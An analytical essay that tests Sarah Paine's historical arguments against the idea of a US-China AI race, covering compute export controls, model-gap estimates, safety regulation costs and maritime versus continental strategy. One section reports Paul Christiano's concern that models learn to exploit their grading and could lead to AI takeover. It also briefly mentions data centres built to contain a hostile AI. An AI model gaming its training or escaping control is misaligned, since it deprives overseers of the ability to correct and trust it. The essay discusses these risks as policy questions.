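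A supporter of chip controls could point to sanctions as a different cause of Soviet technological setbacks. In her Foreign Affairs essay, Paine writes that sanctions can be "particularly effective at setting back technological development", as the Soviets experienced. She also lists export controls among the steps the United States has already taken against its adversaries. This is closer to an endorsement of chip controls than anything she told Patel. But she gives the Soviet example only one sentence and doesn't separate the damage done by sanctions from that done by Soviet planners.

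Paine has also warned about hindsight. After her Russia–China lecture, Patel called Hitler's declaration of war on the United States one of his "crazy moves". Paine replied that it looks crazy only in retrospect, because nobody in 1941, including Americans, knew what American industry could do. She said that once you know the ending, you can work backwards to a plausible explanation, which "may not even be the right story, but it yields the correct answer."

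The Cold War ended only once, which is a serious problem for anyone who reasons from it about AI. Explanations based on technology, alliances, oil prices and Gorbachev's character all fit the outcome, so the outcome doesn't show which of them would apply to AI. Paine has this problem too, since her essay claims the United States can win the second Cold War with the strategy that won the first. At the start of one lecture, she defends her approach by saying that the past is the only database anyone has. This seems right, since people who forecast AI by extending trend lines are also using the past, only a shorter stretch of it. But a single case is weak evidence of how likely something is to happen again, even though it shows that it can happen.

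### Is there a finish line?

One objection is that the US and China may not be in a race, which implies a finish line and usually one winner. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* argues that AI has no objective as clear as the Space Race's goal of landing people on the Moon. In the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China technology specialist Kyle Chan said the idea of a race "flattens everything". American laboratories want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do essentially any cognitive task a person can. Chinese policymakers, whom Chan calls "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", mostly want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices.

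R. David Edelman, a former White House official on the same programme, agreed that the word "race" oversimplifies. He thought American leaders use the idea mainly to justify policies they already favour, but that it is more deeply built into China's economics and politics.

Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, goes further and denies that any threshold would make the leader unbeatable. He argues that rivals copy advances quickly, and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also thinks Washington is wrong to treat the rivalry as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. He prefers to model it as a Stag Hunt. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat for a month, a hunter who settles for a hare eats for a week, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Counting a month as four weeks,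 the stag is the better bet if you think the other hunter is more than 25% likely to join you.

Graylin compares the AI race to a Stag Hunt in which the United States chases the stag of superintelligence alone while China collects hares. The comparison fits awkwardly because catching the stag in a Stag Hunt takes two hunters. If one country can build and use superintelligence by itself, the game is no longer a Stag Hunt. His best defence would be that nobody can build it *safely* alone, which makes his argument depend on how dangerous the technology is.

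Some companies benefit from the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the chief executive of Scale AI attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". Scale AI also sponsored Paine's India lecture. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the rhetoric of a race went well beyond the evidence for one. A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, and Graylin has interests of his own, having spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

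Believers in the race can reasonably reply that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose a rival is always three months behind. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader is only 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable as the rival. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the size of the gap can disagree completely about whether it matters.

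The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the fast case fairly soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), it said AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, doesn't show that a rival will be unable to copy the results.

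The leader would also have to use its three-month lead. Graylin notes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for sensitive work. He argues that unless the government were willing to launch an all-out attack with an untested system, the lead might end before anyone used it. He leaves out less aggressive uses, such as bargaining from strength or fixing the country's own software before a rival can attack it.

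Scott Alexander, who accepts the race as a premise, agrees with Chan about what China is doing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind on models and winning on applications, such as robots and drones. He thinks this is practical unless superintelligence arrives, which would make an advantage in robots less impressive. He and Graylin therefore disagree mostly about the technology. Graylin is wrong if the leading laboratories pull steadily away from their followers as AI takes over more of the research, but the race probably has no finish line if followers keep catching up within months.

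According to the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the answer depends on whether the US and China are in an existential struggle. Paine thinks China's leaders see liberal societies as an existential threat to their rule, so a listener who trusts her on this has one reason to take the race seriously. However, her history provides no evidence about how fast AI will improve.

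### Does dictatorship hold back AI?

In 2023 Patel suggested that the need to censor language models was holding China back. If so, it didn't hold China back for long. By Graylin's figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three by the spring of 2026. That April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. That ranking measures popularity, and the Chinese models cost roughly a tenth as much as the American ones.

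Other estimates of the gap are larger. Edelman told Brookings in June that the American lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask. China is strongest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among them on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. The best closed American models remain some months ahead.

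A shortage of chips explains the remaining lag better than censorship does. Chan says export controls are slowing Chinese laboratories and making it harder for them to train large models, though he expects the controls to push China towards making its own chips. Astral Codex Ten puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, which it equates with a lead of one to two years. It also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips.

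These figures are hard to reconcile with Graylin's, since a country with a tenth of the computing power should be more than three months behind. Perhaps Chinese companies are unusually good at copying, or perhaps benchmark scores overstate their models' abilities. Graylin takes the shrinking gap as evidence that the controls have failed, but it might have shrunk faster without them, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

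The Soviet comparison fits Chinese AI poorly. Paine blamed Soviet backwardness in computing on central planning, but Graylin describes Chinese AI as many companies competing for customers. One of them, MiniMax, earns about 70 per cent of its revenue abroad. According to Graylin, neither Washington nor Beijing knew much about what the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025. The Communist Party can still direct these companies, and sometimes it gets in their way. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing made its companies seek approval to buy it, and remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold.

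Dictatorship may even help a country put AI to use. Alexander expects the Chinese government to override complaints about lost jobs and copyright more easily than an American one could. If he is right, the answer to Paine's question about whether a technology favours dictatorships or democracies may differ between building AI and deploying it.

### Losing control of the technology

In the conflicts Paine describes, people make the decisions on every side. The Soviet submariner who refused to launch during the Cuban Missile Crisis could do so because the weapon could not be launched without him. These conflicts have no counterpart to losing control of advanced AI. If that happened, it would matter little which country had developed the AI first.

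Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

The case for racing depends on how bad losing control of AI would be compared with coming second. If losing control would be five times as bad, a policy that raises the chance of coming first by ten percentage points is worth having only if it raises the chance of losing control by less than two. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as losing control will accept far more risk. Paine's history might inform a judgement about the harm of coming second, but she has offered no view on the harm of losing control.

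Alexander argues that the United States hardly has to choose between AI safety rules and its lead over China. The safety laws under discussion when he wrote mostly required companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. On Astral Codex Ten he guessed that such tests might cost $25 million for a model costing at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1 per cent of the total. People at the laboratories told him that delay and complexity would bring the figure closer to 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for the next round of rules. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

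By Alexander's estimate, if a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, a 2 per cent loss of computing power would shorten that lead by roughly three to six days. By comparison, selling China advanced chips would eliminate most of the US lead. Alexander also argues that safety rules could protect the lead, because a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI is harder for Chinese spies to steal from.

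This weakens the claim that modest rules would make the US lose the race, but it does little to address Christiano's worry. Publishing a safety policy is a small burden, but it doesn't stop a model from learning to game its training. Fixing that might take months of work on each new system. Alexander accepts that stricter rules could one day slow American companies substantially.

A longer delay would be easier to defend if China slowed down too. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions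 made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this.

Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, slowed down without waiting for a treaty. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The episode suggests that a company can pause briefly and stay in the race, but it is little evidence of whether two rival governments could agree to stop for a year.

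Paine's preference for agreements that benefit both sides gives some support to trying to negotiate a slowdown, but it would be hard to check that the other side has complied. Alexander mentions chips that report their location, which would help catch smugglers now and monitor a pause later. If the two governments agreed to inspections of that sort, that would be much better evidence of a shared slowdown than friendly statements after a summit.

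### Land powers and sea powers

The remaining objections are to Paine's theory itself. In *The end of maritime power* (2024), a reply to Paine's interview with the blogger Noah Smith, the economist John Quiggin agrees that the division between maritime and continental powers matters but thinks the age of maritime dominance is over. Ships are barely faster than they were in the early days of steam, while aircraft, missiles and telecommunications have improved enormously. His main evidence is the Black Sea, where Ukraine defeated a Russian fleet even though Ukraine's own navy had lasted one day.

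Paine also uses the defeat in the Black Sea to argue that China's navy could be trapped behind narrow seas. Quiggin thinks ships can't hide in the open ocean either, which would also expose American carriers and convoys. The Black Sea is nearly landlocked, so the fighting there doesn't show which of them is right.

Quiggin and Paine also disagree about trade. Quiggin says most high-value goods now go by air and sea routes have negligible economic importance. Paine's essay partly counters this with figures showing that 90 per cent of traded goods by weight travel by sea and that undersea cables carry 99 per cent of international communications traffic. However, measuring trade by weight overstates the importance of shipping. A blockade could cut off much of China's imported energy and food, but advanced chips are light and valuable enough to fly. The blockade strategy that takes up so much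 of Paine's lectures is therefore a poor model for chip controls, which depend on licences, customs officers and the cooperation of a few manufacturers.

Jakub Grygiel's *The Limits of Sea Power* (2021), published in the Naval War College's own journal, argued that the most significant clashes between great powers were taking place on land. According to The Diplomat's *US Strategists on the Advantages and Limits of Sea Power* (2022), he sees China as a challenger on both land and sea. Paine accepts some of this, writing that China built a large navy and that its embrace of world trade once suggested it might be adopting a maritime outlook. She still calls it continental because it claims its neighbours' land, and she compares its fleet to Germany's, which was large but could not reliably get out to sea in either world war.

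Paine applies the labels "continental" and "maritime" less consistently than a theory based on geography should allow. She writes in her essay that Japan, a group of islands, adopted a "continental paradigm" in the 1930s. She also writes that Britain followed a continental strategy in the First World War and that the United States has lately been drifting towards one. If a sea power counts as continental whenever it starts or joins a ruinous war, the claim that maritime strategy brings peace and wealth becomes hard to test. Some actions by continental powers also fit her theory poorly. A reviewer of *The Japanese Empire* pointed to the Congress of Vienna, the 1815 settlement that continental monarchies did much to arrange. Paine herself says that Europe's wealth compounded during the long peace that followed.

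Paine would reply that geography limits a country's choices but does not determine them. That is reasonable, but it turns the theory into advice about strategy and makes it much less useful for predicting who will win.

Francis Sempa, in *Anti-Trump Geopolitics from a Naval War College Professor*, accuses Paine of turning a contest between land and sea into one between democracy and autocracy. His article is partisan and mostly attacks her political statements, her views on Russia and NATO, and her faith in a rules-based order, but this point has some merit. One of Paine's tests for a maritime power is whether it changes its leaders openly and on schedule, which concerns its government rather than its geography. She would probably not mind the charge, since she thinks dictators invent foreign enemies to justify repression at home. A listener who wants the democracies to build advanced AI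 first is relying on that judgement about dictators, which does not depend on her geographic argument.

Scholars have made similar complaints about older writers in this tradition. *Mahan and Mackinder*, a paper from an Indian defence institute, calls the opposition between sea and land power a false dichotomy. Halford Mackinder was a British geographer who expected railways to favour the great land powers of Eurasia. The geographer Gerry Kearns, writing about Mackinder's modern followers and not about Paine, objects that arguments from geography make a policy look like a necessary response to the environment and put it beyond challenge. A listener who sees the AI race as another round of an ancient contest between land and sea could come to see AI policy in the same way, but geography does not determine whether the United States and China agree to limit what their laboratories build.
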